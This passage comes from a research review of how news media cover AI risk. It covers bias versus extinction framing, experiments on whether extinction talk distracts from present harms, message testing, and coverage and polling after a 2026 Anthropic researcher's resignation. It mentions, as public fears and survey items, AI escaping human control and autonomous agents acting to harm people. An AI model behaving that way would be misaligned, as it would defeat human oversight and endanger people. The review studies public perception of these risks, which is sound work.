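| Safety and failures | A chatbot with no real moral compass and crude safeguards | AI that wipes out humanity or escapes its control |

Left-biased and right-biased outlets both told readers that AI is biased, but they described different victims, and their readers would probably ask for different remedies. A total for "bias" therefore overstates how many articles dealt with discrimination of the kind ProPublica reported. In their safety examples, right-biased outlets wrote about extinction, while left-biased ones wrote about products that didn't work properly. The figures for right-biased outlets come from only about 460 articles.

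### North American caution

Coverage also varies with where a newspaper is published. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and 9 September 2024. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini identify the moral of each story and reduce it to a few keywords. They counted words such as "risk", "fairness" and "safety" as caution, and words such as "progress" and "growth" as innovation.

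North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to have a cautionary moral. Piper and Pearman suspected that North American newspapers are more negative about everything, so they added 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI for comparison. They estimated that 33 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. Among the comparison articles, 41 percent were negative in North America and 15 to 25 percent elsewhere. North American coverage was therefore more negative than other regions' on both kinds of article, and it was less negative about AI than about other subjects. After the researchers adjusted for whether each AI article was positive or negative, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points.

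The models were asked how a story portrayed AI, and a story that warns about AI will usually portray it badly. The adjustment may therefore remove some of the concern about AI that the study was trying to isolate. The comparison articles are better evidence of a general habit of negative reporting. Neither result is specific to extinction, because a story about an unfair loan and one about the end of humanity could both have a cautionary moral.

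### Reports of incidents

Some organisations count harmful events instead of articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tracks incidents in which AI caused harm and hazards that could plausibly have done so. Its tracker uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The trade article *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the average at about 330 new incident reports a month.

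The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes' share of the coverage grew, some shrank, and others came and went. A theme's share can grow because reporters lost interest in something else, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that the harm became more common.

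Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. By October 2025, that year's total had passed the total for 2024. More people were using AI, and more journalists may have been looking for its failures, so the growth in reports doesn't show that harm grew. The OECD says its reports probably cover only some incidents, and according to the AI Incident Database, political bias and readers' interests may influence which incidents make the news.

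These trackers show that reports of present harms kept increasing through 2023, when Weiss-Blatt thought doomsday scenarios were flooding the media. But the trackers only cover incidents, and extinction can't be reported as one, so they can't be used to compare coverage of extinction with coverage of bias.

### Sensational or captured?

Many computer scientists complain that AI journalism is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, looked at the research and concluded nearly the opposite. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he argues that reporters tend to follow the industry's lead and often take its claims at face value.

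Nielsen cites the institute's 2018 study of British news, in which nearly 60 percent of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A review of 30 studies from various countries also found that coverage was mostly positive and focused on economics. Most of this research predates ChatGPT, as Nielsen acknowledges. The later 27-country count gives his view some support, since 62 percent of the articles reported no harm from AI, though an article can leave out harms without being uncritical.

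*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) tests industry influence more closely. Three trained graduate students coded 208 articles about AI that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product described, 71 percent were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent of those that cited nobody with a stake. Of all 208 articles, 155 cited someone from a business and eight cited an activist.

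An article's tone clearly correlates with its sources, but the sources may not cause the tone. A reporter writing about a promising medical tool will naturally call its inventors and describe its benefits. Even among articles that cited only interested parties, about a fifth emphasised drawbacks, usually because the journalist supplied the criticism.

The same study is evidence against the charge of sensationalism, at least for that year. Over half of the 208 articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, and a quarter mentioned bias, marginalisation or inequality. Nine percent mentioned an unforeseen or runaway risk, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. But the sample ends five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether complaints about coverage in 2023 are justified.

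Weiss-Blatt cites a study of British headlines from early 2023, which found that only 13 percent concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. This is evidence that the headlines were gloomy, but not that they were about extinction, since headlines about cheating students or lost jobs are gloomy too. According to Nielsen, she also argues that extinction coverage diverts attention from present problems such as discrimination, inequality and AI's environmental harm. Article counts can't test this distraction hypothesis, but they can show how often each subject appears. The 27-country count goes against her on discrimination but partly supports her on the environment, because articles on existential risk outnumbered those on environmental harm by about four to one.

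Weiss-Blatt's other main charge is that journalists quote warnings of catastrophe without explaining who pays for them. She says reporters rarely mention the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn or the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, whose money supported many organisations concerned with existential risk. The charge remains untested because none of these studies recorded whether articles named a speaker's funders, though it would be fairly easy to check the articles that GPT-4o put in the existential category. Bode blames the technology industry for the doomsday stories, and Bonilla thinks they help AI companies shape regulation in their favour. Counting the subjects of articles can't test either claim, because it doesn't show whether a speaker is sincere or self-interested.

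### Since September 2026

No published study seems to have counted AI news from September 2026 onwards. The data in the studies by Allaham and his co-authors end in October 2024, and Piper and Pearman's end a month earlier. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses a much larger collection of 371,312 newspaper articles, but it covers January 2018 to June 2024, and the paper examines how people make sense of AI rather than comparing coverage of its harms. Such studies are slow to appear, and Piper and Pearman's paper came out two years after the last article in their sample.

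The evidence about autumn 2026 therefore consists mostly of individual broadcasts and complaints. In the *Irish Times* media column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) found that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Piper and Pearman suggest that the morals of AI stories may change less than expected, because they depend partly on each region's general tone. But a newspaper could switch its attention from biased software to extinction while staying equally cautious. The two networks' broadcasts are reason enough not to use 7.24 percent to describe the news today. A new count would be more useful if it gave monthly figures and recorded where each story ran and how many people saw it.

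## Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Counts of articles show which dangers readers hear about, but not how the coverage affects their views. Reading about human extinction could make someone less concerned about biased hiring software, more concerned, or neither. According to the distraction hypothesis, it makes readers less concerned, or it leads the people who could do something about the software to do less.

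Nobody can observe how concerned people would be about present harms if they had talked less about extinction. Talk of extinction could be reducing concern about bias even if that concern grows every year, because it might otherwise have grown faster.

### Readers, newsrooms and budgets

People who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms fear that readers may become less concerned about those harms, that newspapers and broadcasters may cover them less, and that foundations, companies and governments may put less money and effort into reducing them.

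Noema's 2023 essay explains how talk of extinction might reduce concern about present harms. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, researchers can't study every danger, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Rules aimed at a rogue superintelligence could also hinder other rules. For example, limits on publishing models openly might make it harder to see how AI systems work or to prevent monopolies.

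Public concern, press coverage, funding and regulation can each decline without the others. An editor can drop an investigation of tenant-screening software while the tenants rejected by the software remain as angry as before. A foundation's trustees can move a grant from bias to alignment without any change in public opinion. Readers could also lose interest in bias while a regulator continues to fine companies for it. A survey of readers therefore can't show what editors or trustees do, and many critics, including Buolamwini, were talking about institutions.

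### The finite pool of worry

The claim about readers resembles an older idea in psychology, the "finite pool of worry", which Elke Weber developed in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. If people can worry only so much, a new fear reduces their concern about older ones. Some early evidence fitted this idea, since concern about climate change seemed to fall in Britain and the United States during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis.

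Covid-19 was a harder test because it frightened so many people at once. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a 5-point scale. During the pandemic, 55 percent thought climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, and 33 percent thought the opposite. But people tweeted about it less, and the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 to 0.064 percent.

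Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in data from the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite, but found little evidence that worry is. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that Americans shared 80 percent less material about climate change on Facebook as the virus spread in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

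Whether one subject pushes another out of the news seems to depend on how closely they are related. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the three-country research, included 82,000 news articles. When coverage of Covid-19 rose, coverage of climate change and terrorism fell, but coverage of unemployment and the economy also rose.

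One crisis may even make people more worried about another. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analyses a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. Compared with the people least affected by the war, those who said it had changed their lives completely had 2.35 times the odds of being highly worried about climate-related weather rather than hardly worried. But each person was surveyed only once, and anxious people may simply have given high answers to both questions. The paper also cites contrary evidence from an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, in which Europeans who read a mention of Covid-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about the climate.

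Applied to AI, these results make it unlikely that fear of extinction simply uses up people's concern about bias. They make it more plausible that stories about extinction take news space from stories about bias, but only if editors treat the two as separate subjects. If the two are related in the way Covid-19 and unemployment were, coverage of extinction could increase coverage of bias.

### Five headlines

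Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on readers in three online experiments with 10,800 different people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not change them to fit the results.

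In each experiment, one group read the headlines and opening text of five stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms such as bias, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

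The first experiment measured what the paper calls capability, by asking how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm. This wording is ambiguous. Someone who gives extinction a high score might expect it to happen, might only think that AI could cause it, or might be reacting to how terrible it would be. The second experiment therefore asked separately about likelihood (the chance that something would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). The third asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

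Separating likelihood from impact matters because people can answer the two questions very differently. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), American voters rated existential risks from AI as much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but as having a greater impact. A reader of extinction headlines might still think biased hiring is common but decide that it is trivial compared with the end of the world, a change that only the impact question would detect.

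The table shows how people who had read the extinction headlines differed from the control group, in points on the scale (β).

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (adjusted P below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
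| The same (1–10) | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would pass that test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P values allow for this.

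The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the 5-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are also positive, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts negative ones, but only one of the six passes the adjusted test. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

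The exception is the impact of present harms in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points. Critics of extinction talk would expect this effect, and its adjusted P value of 0.051 narrowly missed the threshold. In the third experiment, the estimate was slightly positive, but that experiment was not an exact repeat. It had no British participants, and it asked people to rate every statement about present harms, whereas the second gave each person one at random. The fall could have been due to chance, or it could be real among British people.

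The paper's title says that existential risk narratives "do not distract", which is stronger than the evidence. The third experiment's estimate for impact was +0.11, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. These figures imply a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.40. This rules out a fall of 0.42 among the Americans tested, but not a fall of 0.17. Hoes was more careful in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems.

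### What the headlines could not test

An effect of a sixth of a point would hardly matter if it disappeared by the next morning, but it could matter a good deal if it grew with every story. The experiments can't show which happens, because participants read five headlines once, whereas a regular reader of the news in September 2026 could have seen dozens over several weeks. The participants had also lived through 2023, so even the control group had probably heard warnings of extinction, and the experiments measured the effect of adding five more.

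Longer exposure can change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 percent, and people who had known least about the subject changed most. The audience had chosen to come, and because the paper's conclusions concern only existential risk, they don't show whether anyone left caring less about bias.

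The headlines also did not have to compete with each other. Participants could rate every danger a 10, but someone with ten minutes for the news has to skip some stories. The estimates in the table compare people who read extinction headlines with people who read nothing. They don't measure the effect of printing an extinction story in place of one about bias, which would require comparing readers of the two stories.

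The ratings also don't measure what people would do. Participants in the first two experiments were also asked to rank AI's possible effects and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article concentrates on the ratings. Even signatures on that petition would not show which harms the signers wanted developers to prevent. None of the participants took part as an official deciding what to regulate.

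*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still calls the question contested. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's work with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can leave documented harms less visible. Both could be right, since readers may keep worrying about a harm that officials have stopped looking at.

### The record of 2023

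The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement suddenly increased talk of extinction in the spring of 2023. In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Grunewald (2023) checked whether attention to present harms then fell. Grunewald works on AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about existential risk, but thought the answer would depend on evidence that neither side had looked at.

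Grunewald used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 subjects, people and organisations connected with AI ethics and present harms. The estimates allowed for interest in AI generally. Ten of the effects could not be distinguished from zero. Searches for Bender and for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, seemed to increase with interest in existential risk, while searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics" seemed to decrease.

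Grunewald mentions only copyright as a possible exception to the finding of no harm, and notes that the word covers much more than AI. But the range for "AI ethics", from −0.24 to −0.02 standard deviations, also excludes zero. The effect is small, and searches for both terms were higher after the spring of 2023 than before. All these estimates assume that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic.

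Other measures have similar problems. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another critic of extinction talk, gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time. All three had publicly criticised the warnings, so their new followers may have been more interested in the quarrel than in biased software. Grants to AI ethics groups also remained strong. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. But foundations can take months to decide, so the new grant may reflect priorities set before the spring.

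The evidence from government policy was mixed. New American policy that autumn still covered bias, fraud and privacy. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Grunewald accepts this reasoning but still counts the summit as some evidence that existential risk crowded out other concerns.

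The record makes it very unlikely that interest in present harms collapsed. It can't rule out that talk of extinction slowed the growth of that interest, because ChatGPT was drawing attention to almost everything connected with AI at the same time. The analysis also ends in December 2023, too soon to detect a gradual change in what foundations support.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument premise by premise and found its claims "largely unsupported". They relied partly on Grunewald's evidence, so their paper is not an independent test, and Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They allow that there may be some trade-offs, since someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased material from training data, which might do nothing to prevent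 an existential catastrophe.

At least one prominent critic, Narayanan, has changed his mind. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he said he had believed for more than a year that he had been wrong about distraction. He also doubted that the campaigns for AI safety had weakened those for AI ethics. He thought the two had often benefited from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

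### Worries that go together

Narayanan's point suggests that talk of extinction might help people who campaign against bias. Two goods are complements if buying more of one makes people want more of the other, as with printers and ink, and substitutes if it makes them want less, as with tea and coffee. In 2021 Scott Alexander applied this distinction to public concern in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*. He argued that nobody tells campaigners to worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality, because each scandal makes the other easier to believe. He could hardly think of a pair of worries that people treat as substitutes, apart from near-term and long-term AI risk.

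Surveys show that people who worry about one risk of AI tend to worry about others. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) links the fear that AI may become uncontrollable with greater concern about misinformation and weak regulation. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Americans rated their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI, including a threat to their own jobs. Their answers were consistent enough to form a single scale, with an alpha of .87 (the maximum is 1), which implies an average correlation of about .46 between pairs of questions.

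These correlations don't show that increasing one worry increases another. Someone who distrusts technology companies may hold all of these worries for that reason. Hoes and Gilardi also found that answers about existential and present risks formed two distinct groups, so people don't treat them as a single fear. Their first experiment is better evidence that one worry increases another, because participants who read about extinction also came to think AI more capable of causing present harms. The third experiment found an effect in the same direction, but it was too weak to confirm this.

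The comparison with the police also has a weakness. Brutality and faked evidence both suggest that officers abuse their power. Stories about extinction suggest that AI is extremely capable, whereas many stories about bias suggest that it is crude and makes mistakes. A manager who believes the stories about extinction might trust a hiring program more, but none of the experiments tested this.

### Who could have had the money?

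Complementary worries can still compete for money. Alexander argued that this rarely happens with AI, because the people who paid for work on long-term risk cared about existential threats. If they stopped funding AI safety, they would probably spend the money on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, not on work on biased software. But Alexander also gave an example of real competition, in which money set aside for disability can go either to research into cures or to support for disabled people now.

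More AI budgets resemble the disability fund now than in 2021. A company's ethics and safety teams may compete for the same posts, and a parliamentary committee on AI can hold only a limited number of hearings. Lazar and Nelson noted cuts to ethics teams while companies invested in safety, which fits this pattern. That doesn't show that fear of extinction caused the cuts, since a company might have dropped an ethics team to save money or to avoid criticism from its own staff.

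In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present harms and long-term safety could in theory inform each other. But they think this stops working when funders multiply a small chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, because no present harm can then take priority. This is a serious objection to a foundation that sets its whole budget this way, but it applies much less to ordinary readers, who seldom make such calculations. Müller and Spielkamp also point out that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, though this doesn't show that any of the money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. According to Grunewald, ten American foundations promised in November 2023 to give more than $200 million to work on present harms, but did not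 give a deadline.

Even if someone proved that money had moved from research on bias to research on extinction, that would not settle whether it should have. Moving some money may be sensible if the chance of extinction is 10 percent, but it is a waste if the chance is negligible. Grunewald concluded that people should argue about the size of the risks, because agreeing on that would end the argument about distraction.

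### Better tests

To test the effect on readers, researchers could choose some of the news that people see for two or three months. One group would get extinction stories in place of stories about present harms, another would get them in place of sport, and a control group's news would stay the same. Everyone would then divide real money among charities, and do so again a month later. The researchers would need to decide beforehand what size of effect would be too small to matter. Otherwise, a result near zero would leave the same doubt as the 2024 experiments.

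Sudden events are the most useful for testing whether stories about extinction take news space from stories about bias. Coxon's resignation post brought extinction into the headlines in September 2026 for reasons unrelated to biased software. Researchers could count each newsroom's daily stories before and after the post, as Sisco and colleagues did with Covid-19, and see whether stories about bias fell below their usual number. They should also record what the extinction stories replaced, since it may have been coverage of something else, such as football.

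Studying whether talk of extinction draws money and political effort away from present harms requires records that companies and foundations rarely publish. With those records, researchers could compare organisations that made extinction a priority in 2023 with similar ones that did not, tracking both groups' spending on present harms from several years before 2023. A fairly simple experiment could test the effect on officials. Legislators' staff would read a briefing on AI, which for half of them would include a section on extinction, and then choose subjects for ten committee hearings.

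## What moves the public: message tests and polls

Campaigners want people to know about AI, and also to sign petitions, write to legislators and vote. Those who fear advanced systems disagree about how to persuade the public. Yudkowsky thinks people will support a drastic treaty only if they hear how bad he believes the danger is. Others suspect that most people can't connect extinction with their own lives and would do more about a threat to their jobs or children.

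### Eighteen messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this suspicion on 1,063 Americans. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they compared 18 short messages to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

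They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, chosen at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score such answers is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

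A message that people chose 1,200 times as the most compelling and 500 times as the least would score +0.2.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children came next and did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People more often rejected the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but the results show it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

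Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to raise public concern about AI. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All of them take extinction seriously and want governments to regulate AI, so they had no obvious reason to want the existential messages to fail. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising subjects in a June 2025 survey, and the paper presents the message test as validation. Someone with no stake in the strategy should therefore repeat the test.

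The scores are also relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the average across all 18 messages has to be about zero, and some theme must come last even if every message is persuasive. The test had no control group that saw no messages, so it can't show that the jobs messages changed anyone's mind or that the existential ones didn't. Someone who already fears losing their job may pick the message about jobs because they agree with it.

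Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One mental health message, in which someone describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real, did so badly that removing it raises the theme's average to zero. A better message about extinction might also have scored higher, although in the study theme mattered more than style.

They offer three explanations for why existential messages failed: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and remember things better when they can relate them to themselves. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but its results count somewhat against the first. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, as do stories about children who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, which people in the focus groups raised repeatedly. Both themes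 did better than existential risk. The third explanation, that existential messages lack a personal connection, fits the results better.

### What counts as success

Existential messages look more effective in studies that measure beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made readers think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, and the audience at the Harvard event left with higher estimates of the risk. Neither result contradicts the MaxDiff test, because someone can come to believe that extinction is possible and still find a message about the chatbot her daughter uses a better reason to write to her senator.

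A high MaxDiff score doesn't guarantee action. Nobody in the test had to sign or send anything, so the most compelling theme might not have produced the most signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that people in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

Campaigners also have to consider which policies the signatures would support. The hope in the paper is that concern about everyday harms will create demand for laws that reduce AI's risks in general. That could happen if the laws set up an agency with the power to inspect AI companies. But people worried about jobs might instead win grants for retraining, which would do nothing to keep a powerful system under control.

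Another measure is public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. On this evidence, coverage of one death drew more attention than statements signed by hundreds of eminent people. The researchers predicted that a bold message about extinction would get people's attention but that most would then dismiss it. Ten months after they published, one such message drew more attention than any before it.

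### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that neither company was acting responsibly.

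Coxon's argument was more specific than the line quoted around the world. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In his view, researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a less careful rival to overtake them, and private companies should not make that decision alone. He suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested.

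Similar resignations had happened before, but this one was unusual because of the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and added of the chance that AI would kill all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

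By 10 September Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune. Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of people was probably lower, since X can count the same person's views more than once.

### From "I personally think" to "by 2036"

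Hubinger's figure is his personal estimate of a probability. There is no record of similar events to check it against, as Narayanan and Kapoor say of all such estimates, so another expert with the same information could reasonably give a very different figure.

Some outlets made this clear. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quoted the words "I personally think". Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* said the number "needs an important footnote" because it was not official. Huamani left the number out.

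Headlines were less precise. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* makes the estimate sound like a measured property of AI. The article quotes Hubinger's wording and his clarification that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about a future superintelligence, but anyone who read only the headline could have thought he meant the chatbot on their phone. Leong (2026), on a technology site, went further with *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*. That headline drops the probability and attributes Hubinger's ten-year timeframe to Coxon, who had spoken of the end of the decade. Newport's headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presents the estimate as a threat.

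Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, more usefully compared Hubinger's estimate with a survey. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts had asked machine-learning researchers about extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The typical answer was 5 percent when the question was about advances in AI generally, and 10 percent when it was about people losing control of advanced AI. So Hubinger's estimate was not unusual. But the survey is also a reason to distrust such numbers, because the wording of the question seems to have doubled the answer. A catastrophe from losing control of AI can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI of any kind.

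Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained why the number shocked people. Inside an AI company, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but the public heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety say the next generation of planes had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Many commentators called the reply either a blunder or a way to market Anthropic's products. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but said it would be reckless not to take them seriously.

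### The polls that followed

Pollsters began surveying the public within a week. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a Politico poll of 2,064 adults. Reuters/Ipsos and AP-NORC polls followed. Lange (2026) described the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026) covered the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

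| Poll | Dates in September 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico | 13–15 | Pause AI because it is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
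| AP-NORC | 24–28 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 | The greater concern: people who use AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents | 52% people, 33% agents |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 | Whether AI will do more harm or good in daily life | 53% harm, 34% good |

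The Politico figure of 63 percent combines the first three answers, and headlines exaggerated what it showed, much as they had with Hubinger's estimate. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described people who saw a risk as afraid, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described them as terrified. But 26 of the 63 points come from people who called the risk moderate. Only 37 percent thought it significant or almost certain, and they may not have been terrified either.

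Small differences in wording matter a good deal. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, a claim that is easy to agree with. About seven months earlier, 41 percent were concerned when YouGov asked about the possibility that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race. Someone worried about AI should also have said yes to YouGov, since AI is a technology. The gap must therefore reflect the wording, the events of the summer or differences between the polls, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

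Poll results also depend on the options offered. Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48 percent chose a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is continuing probably want something milder.

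CBS also found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Only a third of Quinnipiac's respondents chose autonomous agents, but the results are compatible because Quinnipiac asked which danger worried people *more*. Someone can worry about a rogue AI and still think a terrorist using a chatbot is the bigger threat.

The same distinction helps reconcile the polls with the message test. AP-NORC asked how important various aims were for the government. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A risk from advanced systems therefore tied with jobs in the poll, but when the MaxDiff test made people choose, existential risk scored far below jobs. Part of the difference may come from the eleven months of news between the two surveys and from the wording,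 since "human control" sounds less alarming than extinction. But people also often rate everything as important when they don't have to choose.

### Did the episode change minds?

The polls taken after Coxon's post can't show its effect without comparable polls from before it. Quinnipiac had asked its general question in March, when 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so the 53 percent in September was not an increase. Reuters/Ipsos, which also asked the same question before and after the post, found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent, the highest since it began asking in March.

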